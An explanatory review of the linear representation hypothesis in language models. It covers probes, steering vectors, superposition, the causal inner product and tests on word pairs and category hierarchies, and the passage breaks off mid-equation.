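# Do language models represent concepts as directions? How far the linear representation hypothesis holds, and what would falsify it

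## What it means for a language model to represent a concept as a direction

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with them. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as gender or grammatical number corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. A weighted sum of the numbers would then give the concept's value, and adding a fixed list of numbers would change it. Many of the tools researchers use to inspect or alter a model's internals are based on a similar assumption, so much other work depends on how far the hypothesis holds.

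### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Most current models use a design called the transformer, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* by following a single token through the network. The model first turns the token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The token "bank" starts with the same vector in every sentence. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, so "water" and "mud" earlier in the text shift the vector for "bank" towards the riverbank meaning and away from the financial one. Layers called multi-layer perceptrons alternate with the attention layers and transform each token's vector separately. Each layer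 adds its output to the token's running vector, which is called the residual stream. At the end, one more matrix converts this vector into a score for each possible next token.

An activation is the vector a model holds at one layer and one token. In a large model, it has thousands of entries. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, report that entries that each match a single concept seem to be rare in large language models. There is no reason to expect such matches in the residual stream, because one could apply an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation, to the whole space and undo it in the weights that follow. The entries would be completely different, but the model would give identical outputs. Researchers therefore look for directions, which may run at any angle to the axes.

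### A worked example

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses unfinished sentences such as "The keys on the table", where the model must favour "are" over "is". In an invented example where activations have only two entries, the activation is (1, −2) at the last token of "The key on the table" and (2.8, 0.4) at the last token of "The keys on the table". These two texts are a counterfactual pair, meaning that they differ only in grammatical number. Subtracting the first activation from the second gives (1.8, 2.4), an arrow of length 3. Dividing by that length gives d = (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1 that is a candidate direction for "plural".

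The projection of an activation on d is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The singular sentence gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1, and the plural one gives 0.6 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 2. A threshold halfway between them, at 0.5, gives a classifier that labels higher projections plural and lower ones singular. It should also work on sentences that weren't used to find d. If "The dog near the fence" produces (1, −1) and "The dogs near the fence" produces (3, 0), the projections are −0.2 and 1.8, so both sentences are classified correctly.

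A linear probe does the same thing, but a fitting procedure picks its weights and threshold from labelled examples. Those weights may differ from d. In this toy case, a probe with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 2 ignores the second entry and still sorts all four sentences correctly. Real activations have thousands of entries, which leaves far more room for probes that differ from d but still classify the examples correctly.

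To steer a model, one adds a multiple of d to the activation and lets the model continue from there. Adding 2d to the activation for "The dog near the fence" gives (2.2, 0.6), whose projection on d is 1.8, the same as that of the plural sentence. The result still differs from the plural sentence's activation, (3, 0), because steering changes only the component along d. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding α times any vector v, even a random one, raises the projection on v by α times the squared length of v. Since the projection rises whatever vector is added, d counts as a steering vector for the plural only if adding it also makes the model raise the probability of "are" relative to that of "is".

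### Readable is not the same as used

Suppose a probe finds a direction in some layer that predicts grammatical number with near-perfect accuracy. The probe is fitted separately, after the model is trained, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model uses that direction to choose a verb. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this disconnect as a main limitation of probing, which can show that activations correlate with a property but not whether the property affects the model's predictions.

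A probe can recover a value that a network does not use to compute its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small network that adds three digits i, j and k. Its three hidden numbers equal i + j, i + j + k and k, and it multiplies them by the output weights 0, 1 and 0. For the inputs 3, 4 and 2, the hidden numbers are 7, 9 and 2, and the output is 9. A probe on the first hidden number recovers i + j without error, which could be mistaken for confirmation that the network adds the first two digits and then the third. But the output does not depend on the first hidden number, so changing it from 7 to 1,000 leaves the output at 9.

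The same gap appears in networks not designed to show it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties from a pretrained language model's representations and measured how its predictions changed. They found that high probe accuracy for a property did not mean that the model used it. They also cite earlier results in which probes, under certain conditions, scored above chance on linguistically meaningless noise labels. A probe can do some of the learning itself, and a more flexible probe can do more, which is one reason to keep probes linear. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 with a rich catalogue of the information present in activations, but warn that drawing conclusions from its presence still requires care.

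To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers can intervene on the activation and observe how the output changes. They can delete the component along the direction, as in the amnesic experiments, or add to it, as in steering. A third method, activation patching, overwrites the component with its value on a different input. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2024 case in which researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and even on images of it. This was only a correlation until the researchers fixed the direction's value at ten times its normal maximum. When they then asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The result shows that later layers respond to the direction, so it is not a mere by-product. But because the value was so far above the normal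 range, the result provides little evidence of how much those layers depend on the direction at ordinary values.

### More concepts than dimensions

A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model seems to need far more features than that. Under the proposed solution, called superposition, the model stores features along nearly perpendicular directions and tolerates some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranging their directions as a regular pentagon with neighbours 72° apart. Levine calculates the interference in this arrangement. If two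 neighbouring features are both active with value 1, projecting onto either direction gives 1.31 instead of 1, because its neighbour interferes. If the two active features are not neighbours, the error is larger: each projection gives 0.19, while the absent feature between them gives 0.62. Superposition works because features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, and because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

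If features overlap like this, inspecting an activation one entry at a time won't identify them. Researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns many more directions than the activation has entries and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. Researchers then check which texts activate each direction most strongly and try to name it. This procedure produced the Golden Gate Bridge direction, along with millions of others. Levine asks whether such a network recovers features that the model actually uses or imposes a new coordinate system in which the activations are merely easier to describe. The weighted sum also never reproduces the activation exactly.

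### From word vectors to language models

The idea is older than the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the word vectors inside a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model that processes a sentence one word at a time. They noticed that pairs of words in the same relation tended to differ by roughly the same vector. For example, "apple" minus "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars", and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was very close to "queen". They could therefore answer questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" by computing b − a + c and picking the word whose vector made the smallest angle with the result. On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, their best vectors got 39.6% right, while guessing would get a small fraction of one percent.

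Scores rose quickly on what had become the standard analogy test, a set of 19,544 questions from Google. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, reached 75.0% with word vectors derived from counts of which words occur near which others. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, point out that more than half of the Google test's semantic questions concern a single relation, capital to country. They assembled a broader test, BATS, with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. GloVe vectors they trained themselves scored 80.4% on the Google test but only 28.5% on BATS.

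Since only the questions had changed, the drop is evidence about the relations. Gladkova and colleagues give a full breakdown for a second set of vectors, where the same relations were easy and hard as with GloVe. In one version, the method got capitals right 77% of the time and regular plurals 71%, but part and whole ("car" and "engine") only 3% and animals and their shelters ("fox" and "den") 0%. It scored 25% on male and female, the relation behind the famous example. The method bars the three words in the question from being the answer, so a correct "queen" shows only that "queen" was the nearest of the remaining words, and "king" may have been nearer still. A failure may mean that the vectors lack the relation, or that they hold it in a form that a constant offset cannot retrieve. BATS did refute the inference that because the method works for a few relations, it works for relations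 in general.

Unlike a word vector, which is fixed, an activation deep in a language model depends on everything that came before it, so the idea had to change somewhat to apply to language models. In the form most people now cite, from Elhage and colleagues, each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and when several features are active with values x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Only this last step is linear, and the model can compute the values from the text in an arbitrarily complicated way. Elhage and colleagues cited the word-vector results as support and argued that, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums, it can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step. They also conceded that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which makes the hypothesis considerably harder to refute.

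The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" was used only occasionally until 2022, once in 1976 for the idea that people picture numbers along a line, and then spread quickly. In his December 2023 talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, the researcher Victor Veitch called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and complained that its meaning was unclear. Using Google Scholar searches, Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the term in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. These counts don't measure support for the hypothesis because, by Lee and colleagues' classification, a large share of this literature assumes it to justify a probe, a steering vector or a sparse autoencoder, and never tests it.

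The studies that test the hypothesis, as listed by Lee and colleagues, repeatedly use a few model families with downloadable weights, especially Llama 2, and often test concepts with two opposed values. Given the BATS results, nobody should assume that these findings generalize. Does the hypothesis hold for other kinds of concept and in other models? And what observation would show that it does not, given that some people take it to mean that all features are directions and others mean only that some are?

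## The different claims called the linear representation hypothesis

Researchers who accept the linear representation hypothesis may still disagree about how many features it covers, whether a feature can need more than one dimension, and whether the hypothesis concerns how a model builds its activations or how an observer can read them. Someone can accept some versions of the hypothesis and reject others, so each version needs its own definition and evidence.

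### Some features or nearly all

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of the hypothesis. The weak reading is that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, and the strong reading is that they represent all or the vast majority of them this way. If a network uses 1,000 features and researchers have found directions for 50 of them, the weak claim is true, but the strong claim is still open because the other 950 could be represented in any way. The 50 are also not a fair sample, because probes and sparse autoencoders search for directions and so tend to find the features that have them.

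Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought considerable evidence supported the weak claim and called the strong one much more speculative. The weak claim, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute because, as Lee and colleagues point out, its defenders can say of any counterexample that it was never one of the "some". A single counterexample would refute the claim that all features are directions. The claim that the "vast majority" are is harder to test because nobody has a full list of a model's features.

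People often combine the strong claim with what Smith calls monosemanticity, the further assumption that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. Neither assumption implies the other. For example, a model that repeats some internal step might store the number of repetitions along a direction. That count would be a feature, but it wouldn't match any property of the text, so nobody could name it by looking at the texts that activate it. A catalogue of named directions would describe a model completely only if both assumptions held.

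One of Smith's reasons for doubting the strong claim comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know a rule tacitly, without storing it anywhere. A network might move chess knights correctly because many small circuits together produce legal moves, with no variable for the rule itself. This example does not contradict the literal strong claim, which covers only the features a model has, because the network has no feature for the rule. But it undermines the inference that if a model knows something, it must have a direction for it. Smith suspects that this inference is a key reason researchers expect to find orders of magnitude more features in language models than they have found so far.

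### Adding and scaling

Neither of Smith's claims explains what it takes to represent a feature as a direction. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, returned to this question in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that the earlier definition had conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He kept the word "linear" for the second idea, which has two parts. A model represents several features at once by adding their vectors ("composition as addition"), and a more intense feature has a longer vector that points the same way ("intensity as scaling").

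For example, suppose activations have two entries, a text about a cat produces (1, 0), and a happy text that doesn't mention a cat produces (1, 1). If addition holds, a happy text about a cat produces the sum, (2, 1). Addition would fail if the happy cat text produced (0, 3) instead. If scaling holds, a text that is twice as happy and doesn't mention a cat produces (2, 2). Scaling would fail if that text produced (0, 2), which points in a different direction from (1, 1).

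According to Olah, these two properties matter much more than whether features are one-dimensional. Most interpretability work could adapt with little change if some features turned out to need several dimensions, but if addition and scaling failed, researchers would have to reopen basic questions, such as how to think about a model's weights. Olah also considered a third condition, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but was not sure how to formalise it or whether it belonged in the definition.

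### One dimension or several

A model could store a compass heading as a vector with two entries, with north at (0, 1), east at (1, 0) and the other headings elsewhere on the unit circle. Northeast and southeast both have a projection of 0.71 on the east direction, so that projection is not enough to tell them apart. The model needs both entries, and they depend on each other. If the first is 1, for example, the second must be 0. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence, because rotation leaves the circle unchanged. The heading can still satisfy both of Olah's conditions, because the model can add the heading's vector to those of other features and can use the vector's length for intensity, as long as the angle alone gives the heading.

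Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) turned this into a general test in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. They suggest that a place might split into latitude and longitude, which would be independent. A dog's breed would split in the second way if each breed had its own direction, because only one would be active at a time. A compass heading splits in neither way, so it is a multidimensional feature.

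Engels and colleagues describe the hypothesis as historically combining two claims, that all representations lie along lines and that a model's state is a sparse sum of them. They reject the first and keep a modified form of the second, in which an activation is a sum V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …. Each fᵢ is a short list of numbers, and each matrix Vᵢ maps that list into a small subspace nearly perpendicular to the others. The older version is the special case in which every fᵢ is a single number.

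This dispute is partly about description. The heading can be described as the sum of an east–west feature and a north–south feature, which keeps features one-dimensional, but the two features then always constrain each other. Olah suggests continuity as a criterion. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a single continuous feature. Every set of activations lies in some subspace, if only the whole space, so the subspace version of the hypothesis is informative only if the subspaces are small. Engels and colleagues set no limit on their size.

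### Stored as a sum or readable by a probe

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) states the hypothesis much as Elhage and colleagues did, saying that an activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors. This claim concerns how the model builds an activation, whereas a linear probe tests whether a feature's value can be read from it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calls the first property linear representation and the second linear accessibility.

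The cat and happiness vectors from before, (1, 0) and (1, 1), show the difference. A text with a cat value of 1 and a happiness value of 2 produces (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (3, 2). Its projection on the cat vector is 3, which is too high because the happiness vector contributes 2. A probe with weights (1, −1) is perpendicular to the happiness vector, so it gives the correct cat value, 3 − 2 = 1. A probe with weights (0, 1) is likewise perpendicular to the cat vector and gives the correct happiness value, 2. In this example, the vector the model adds for each feature is 45° from the probe vector that recovers its value.

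Garg and colleagues prove that this angle can be close to 90° for every feature at once. They start with nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for each feature, and use each as both the feature's storage vector and its probe. They then add one long shared vector to all the storage vectors and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the probes. If the shared vectors have length 3, the cosine between a feature's storage vector and its probe is only about 0.1. The probes still work because the two shared vectors barely overlap. This arrangement needs long vectors. If all storage vectors and probes must have length 1, a feature's two vectors nearly coincide. The result also explains why a sparse autoencoder can have different encoder and decoder weights for the same feature. The encoder weights are used to read the feature and the decoder weights to write it, so neither has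 to be the feature's only true direction.

A model can also store features as a sum without making them linearly readable. Suppose three features have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and only one is active at a time. A nonlinear readout can identify the active feature by checking which line the activation lies on. But no linear probe can isolate the third feature, because a probe that gives 0 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1) also gives 0 on their sum, (1, 1). More generally, Garg and colleagues prove that storing features for linear readout can require more dimensions than storing them for nonlinear readout.

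A feature's value can also be read linearly from activations that are not that value times a fixed vector. For example, if the values 1, 2 and 3 produce the activations (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), the first entry gives the value exactly, but doubling the value doesn't double the activation. The activation is a sum of features times fixed vectors only if we count the value's square as a second feature.

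### Displacements and probes change differently

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it specifies which changes merely redescribe that representation. Suppose one replaces every activation h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, and adjusts whatever reads the activations to match. A displacement v is the difference between two activations, so it becomes Av. A probe w has to change in a way that preserves its readout. Because A⁻¹ undoes A,

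w · h = w · (A⁻¹Ah) = (A⁻ᵀw) · (Ah),

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. The probe therefore becomes A⁻ᵀw.

For the cat and happiness example, let A be the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), which subtracts an activation's second entry from its first. Then A⁻ᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), so it adds a probe's first entry to its second.

| Vector | Rule | Before | After |
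|---|---|---|---|
| Cat displacement | Av | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Happiness displacement | Av | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cat probe | A⁻ᵀw | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Happiness probe | A⁻ᵀw | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Activation with cat 1, happiness 2 | Ah | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |

The cat probe reads 1 and the happiness probe reads 2, both before and after the change. By the equation above, the readings of every other probe on every activation also stay the same. Yet the cosine between the two displacements falls from 0.71 to 0, and the cosine between the cat displacement and the cat probe rises from 0.71 to 1. Someone comparing cosines would call the two concepts related in the first description and unrelated in the second. Transforming the cat probe by the rule for displacements would turn it into (2, −1), which reads 0 instead of 1.

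The two rules agree for every vector only when A is a rotation or a reflection. Yao and colleagues prove that the only way of converting probes into displacements that remains consistent under all invertible changes is to send every probe to zero. The conversion requires an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Many researchers assume the ordinary inner product without saying so when they compare a probe with a steering vector by cosine similarity or steer with a probe's weights.

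How much this matters depends on the part of the transformer. An attention layer gives each token a query vector and a key vector, and uses their dot products to set how much information to take from each token. In the basic design, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every output unchanged. Two models with identical outputs can therefore have different cosines between their keys. This change does not affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to reject cosines there.

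One objection is that training produces a particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but insist that researchers show the geometry recurs across training runs before attributing it to anything more general. Someone who only wants to steer one model can accept that restriction, but a general theory of how language models represent concepts has to hold across training runs.

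### When evidence does not carry over

High probe accuracy is evidence that a concept can be read from a model's activations, but it doesn't show that the probe's weights are a good direction for steering. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested this for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared probe weights with difference-in-means directions, which run from the average activation on neutral texts to the average on texts that express the concept. At equal length, the model's output was 26.4% more sensitive to small movements along the difference-in-means directions. This measure counts any change in the output, even one unrelated to the concept. But when Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions with a large effect on the output, median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection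 accuracy fell by only 3%.

Computing a direction from a displacement does not guarantee that it controls the model's behaviour either. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied whether Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, distinguishes paper gains and losses from realised ones. They averaged the difference in activations over 756 matched pairs of prompts, and the resulting direction separated held-out prompts too. They then added it while the model chose a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. Steering towards "realised" at strength 50 raised the average bet by 7.24 francs, and steering the opposite way raised it by 11.80. The median change was zero at every strength they tried. The model may not base its bets on this concept. When Walsh and Barkett asked it to classify the prompts instead, a version of the direction computed from more data shifted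 its answers slightly, in the way they expected.

*Steering the Language Axis* finds that the language a model writes in is linearly readable and that adding a direction reliably changes it across several model families and sizes. Removing that direction did not completely erase the language's identity, so even when reading and steering both succeed, the direction may be only part of a broader representation.

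One response is to prove that the versions are connected. According to Lee and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Park, Choe and Veitch distinguishes three claims about a concept: its counterfactual pairs share a subspace, a probe can measure it, and a steering vector can change it. A suitable inner product unifies the three claims. This is the kind of explicit link that Yao and colleagues demand, but the theory applies only to the last layer.

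Lee and colleagues propose a narrower definition, under which researchers first specify a model, a layer, a feature, a set of texts and a tolerated error. They then test separately whether a linear function predicts the feature within that error and whether a chosen intervention changes the output as it should. For example, one might claim that a linear function predicts grammatical number at layer 10 of a given model with at most 2% error on a given set of sentences. Such a claim covers less than the weak claim, but a single experiment could falsify it.

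| Claim | Content | Left open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak claim | Some or many features are directions | Which features, and how many | Smith |
| Strong claim | All or nearly all features are directions | Whether people can name them | Smith, who doubts it |
| Addition and scaling | Vectors of different features add, and intensity sets a vector's length | Whether a feature has one dimension or several | Olah |
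| One-dimensional features | Every feature lies along a line | Which features the model has | Elhage and colleagues; Engels and colleagues dispute it |
| Low-dimensional features | Every feature has a small subspace, and an activation is a sum across subspaces | How small the subspaces are, and what shape the values form | Engels and colleagues |
| Linear storage | An activation is a sum of feature values times fixed vectors | Whether a linear probe can recover the values | Wattenberg and Viégas; Garg and colleagues |
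| Linear readout | A weighted sum of an activation's entries recovers a feature's value | How the model builds the activation, and whether it uses the feature | Garg and colleagues |
| Constant displacement | Changing a concept shifts the vector by roughly the same amount in every pair | Whether adding that shift changes the output | Mikolov and colleagues, for word vectors |
| Formation and use | In one specified setting, a linear function predicts a feature, and intervening on it changes the output as expected | Other models, layers, features and texts | Lee and colleagues |

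## Word pairs, categories and hierarchies

The best-tested concepts are those with counterfactual word pairs, such as "king" and "queen". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) worked out the theory that links displacements, probes and steering vectors for these concepts. A sequel extended the theory to categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, and to hierarchies of categories. Critics replied that random vectors would pass many of the same tests.

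### From word pairs to probes and steering vectors

The theory is based on how a transformer computes the probability of each possible next token. Let λ be the last layer's activation for the text so far. Every token y in the vocabulary has an output vector γ(y), one row of the matrix that converts activations into scores. The score of y is λ · γ(y), and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score.

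Park and colleagues first define linearity by displacement. A concept W is linear if the output vectors of all its counterfactual pairs differ in the same direction, so that γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") are both positive multiples of one vector, γ_W. A linear probe then follows in one line, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference between their scores:

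log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king")) = a (λ · γ_W),

where a is a positive number that depends on the pair. The vector γ_W therefore works as a probe for the gender of the next word. A probe fitted to examples could come out differently. If most French texts in the examples were about men, it might treat French as a sign of maleness, which γ_W would not.

A steering vector for gender must raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing any concept that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and language are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. By the equation above, adding a vector λ_W to the activation changes the log ratio of a gender pair by a positive multiple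 of λ_W · γ_W, and that of a language pair by a multiple of λ_W · γ_Z, where W is gender and Z is language. So λ_W steers gender alone if λ_W · γ_W is positive and λ_W · γ_Z is zero for every concept Z that is causally separable from gender.

### The causal inner product

In general, γ_W does not meet this condition. Suppose a vocabulary has four words with the output vectors (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". The gender displacement is (1, 0) and the French displacement is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the scores of "queen" and "roi" by 1 each, so it pushes the model towards French as much as towards the feminine.

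Something has to convert the displacement into a steering vector. As Yao and colleagues argued, that requires an inner product. Training does not supply one, because matching changes to the output vectors and activations can alter the angles but leave every probability the same. Park and colleagues therefore choose the inner product by a principle: causally separable concepts should be perpendicular. They prove that an inner product with this property, which they call a causal inner product, turns each γ_W into the matching λ_W. The one they use is

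⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how strongly each pair of entries varies together across the vocabulary. The steering vector is then λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W. In the four-word example, the covariance matrix has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying the gender displacement by the inverse gives (4, −4). Adding this to an activation raises the scores of "queen" and "reine" by 4 and doesn't change those of "king" and "roi".

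One can get the same inner product by whitening the output vectors and then taking their ordinary inner product. Whitening subtracts the vectors' average and multiplies the result by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), which spreads the vocabulary equally in all directions.

The formula assumes that the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, so knowing that a word is French gives almost no information about its gender. The four-word vocabulary satisfies this exactly because each combination occurs once. The formula also requires as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, which is 4,096 for Llama 2 7B. Even then, one positive number per dimension remains undetermined. Park and colleagues set all these numbers to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so.

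### Twenty-seven concepts in Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, most of them from BATS. Ten concern verb forms, such as "accept" and "accepted". Others include plurals, gender, capitals, the colours of things, capitalisation, how common a word is, and four pairs of languages. Each word had to be a single token, which ruled out "princess" because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess". This left between 4 and 63 word pairs per concept, including 11 for gender.

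For each concept, each word pair's displacement was projected onto the average displacement of the other pairs. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the pairs aligned with this average substantially better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The theory assumes something much stronger, that all pairs for a concept point in exactly the same direction.

The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats", which had also scored only 3% in BATS. It may have failed because no single change turns a thing into its part, since a bus has wheels and windows as well as seats. A shortage of pairs probably doesn't explain the failure, because this relation had 13 pairs and the relation between pronouns and their possessives passed with 4. Lee and colleagues note that researchers also failed to find the relation between companies and their chief executives in other models.

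Under the causal inner product, most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular, and most of the exceptions were between related concepts, such as different verb forms or different language pairs. But the ordinary inner product gave similar results in Llama 2, which surprised Park and colleagues. The better evidence for their formula comes from Google's Gemma 2B, where the causal inner product reflected the concepts' meanings and the ordinary one did not.

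The direction from French to Spanish, computed from word pairs alone, separated random passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. This is a stronger test than the one with held-out pairs because it applies the direction to activations on running text rather than to more words from the vocabulary.

To test steering, Park and colleagues used 15 unfinished sentences that the model would continue with "king". Adding the gender vector raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change that of "King" relative to "king". The most likely next token became "queen" after "Long live the", and "woman", with "queen" second, after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a". At the last layer, adding a vector v changes the log ratio of two words' probabilities by v · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), whatever the sentence, so the 15 sentences are not independent tests,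 and the experiment mostly measures the geometry of the output vectors again.

### Categories as corners

Many concepts have no counterfactual pairs. No word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal, and "mammal" has no single opposite among birds, reptiles and fish. Park, Choe and colleagues therefore gave each value of a category its own vector in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024).

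"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" requires that adding the vector for "animal" make animal words more likely without favouring one kind of animal over another. If "cat" had a larger projection on this vector than "dog", steering towards animals would favour cats over dogs. So all animal words must have the same projection, and with a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a projection of 0. The shared projection also fixes the vector's length. In the earlier theory, a concept had a direction but no length, so adding or subtracting concepts had no clear meaning. With lengths fixed, subtracting the vector for "mammal" from the vector for "bird" gives the direction from mammals to birds.

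A whole category is then a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the vectors of its values. Three values make a triangle and four make a tetrahedron. The values can't all lie on one line if the model is to vary them freely. If "mammal", "bird" and "fish" were points on a line, no movement along it could make fish more likely without also changing the odds between mammals and birds. In a triangle, a movement towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side can. A category with k values therefore needs k − 1 dimensions. This is compatible with the claim that features are one-dimensional, as long as "is a mammal" and "is a bird" count as separate features, like the dog breeds in the example from Engels and colleagues.

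### Kinds as perpendicular additions

The same requirement produces a geometry for "is a kind of". Adding the animal vector must not change the odds between mammals and birds, so the animal vector has to be perpendicular to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors. Park and colleagues prove that it is also perpendicular to the mammal vector minus the animal vector, so the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular addition. For example, if "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "mammal" could be (2, 1, 0) and "bird" (2, 0, 1). The cosine between "mammal" and "bird" is 0.8 because they share the animal component. If real models work this way, a sparse autoencoder used to find separate directions for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would have trouble distinguishing them. Park and colleagues suggest looking for the additions instead.

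To test these predictions, they used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, from general to specific. They kept every category with at least 50 words in Gemma 2B's vocabulary, which left 593 noun and 364 verb categories. After whitening the output vectors, they used a form of linear discriminant analysis to estimate a vector for each category, looking for a direction on which the category's words have large and similar projections.

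The first prediction held for most categories. Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and scaled the projections so that members should score 1. The held-out words scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0, so the result depends on what the words mean. Across the hierarchy, a parent's vector was nearly perpendicular to the vector added to it to get its child's vector, with a cosine close to 0. Results for nouns in Llama 3 8B were largely the same. In Gemma, the perpendicularity disappeared with the ordinary inner product.

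They also added the direction from one general category to another and measured the change in log ratio between pairs of words. The table gives the average and standard deviation over word pairs.

| Direction added | Change between the general categories | Contrast lower in the hierarchy | Change in that contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
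| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The lower contrasts barely move on average, as the theory predicts, but individual word pairs do. A change of 1.22 multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.4, so steering towards animals would noticeably favour the mammal in some mammal-reptile pairs and the reptile in others. Because Park and colleagues estimated these vectors from the categories' full word lists, the table does not show how well the directions work on new words.

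### Would random vectors pass the same tests?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reran the code on cases where it should have failed. When they used emotions as the categories, the vectors for joy and sadness were about as perpendicular as those in the animal hierarchy, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They also made up five nonsense categories of roughly 100 unrelated objects each, and these were perpendicular and formed polytopes as well. Replacing Gemma's output vectors with random, untrained ones gave the same result for the animal categories.

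Part of the explanation is the number of dimensions. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For Gemma 2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.02. Whitening makes the words' vectors more nearly perpendicular. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper that Veitch co-wrote, similarly reports that simulated concepts tended to become nearly perpendicular whether or not they depended on one another.

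The hierarchy test has a further problem, which Golechha and colleagues illustrate with invented words. Suppose three words have perpendicular vectors a, b and c of length 1. Call all three "bleggs" and call the first one a "lant", so that a lant is a kind of blegg. If a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, then

blegg · lant = 1/3 and blegg · blegg = 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3,

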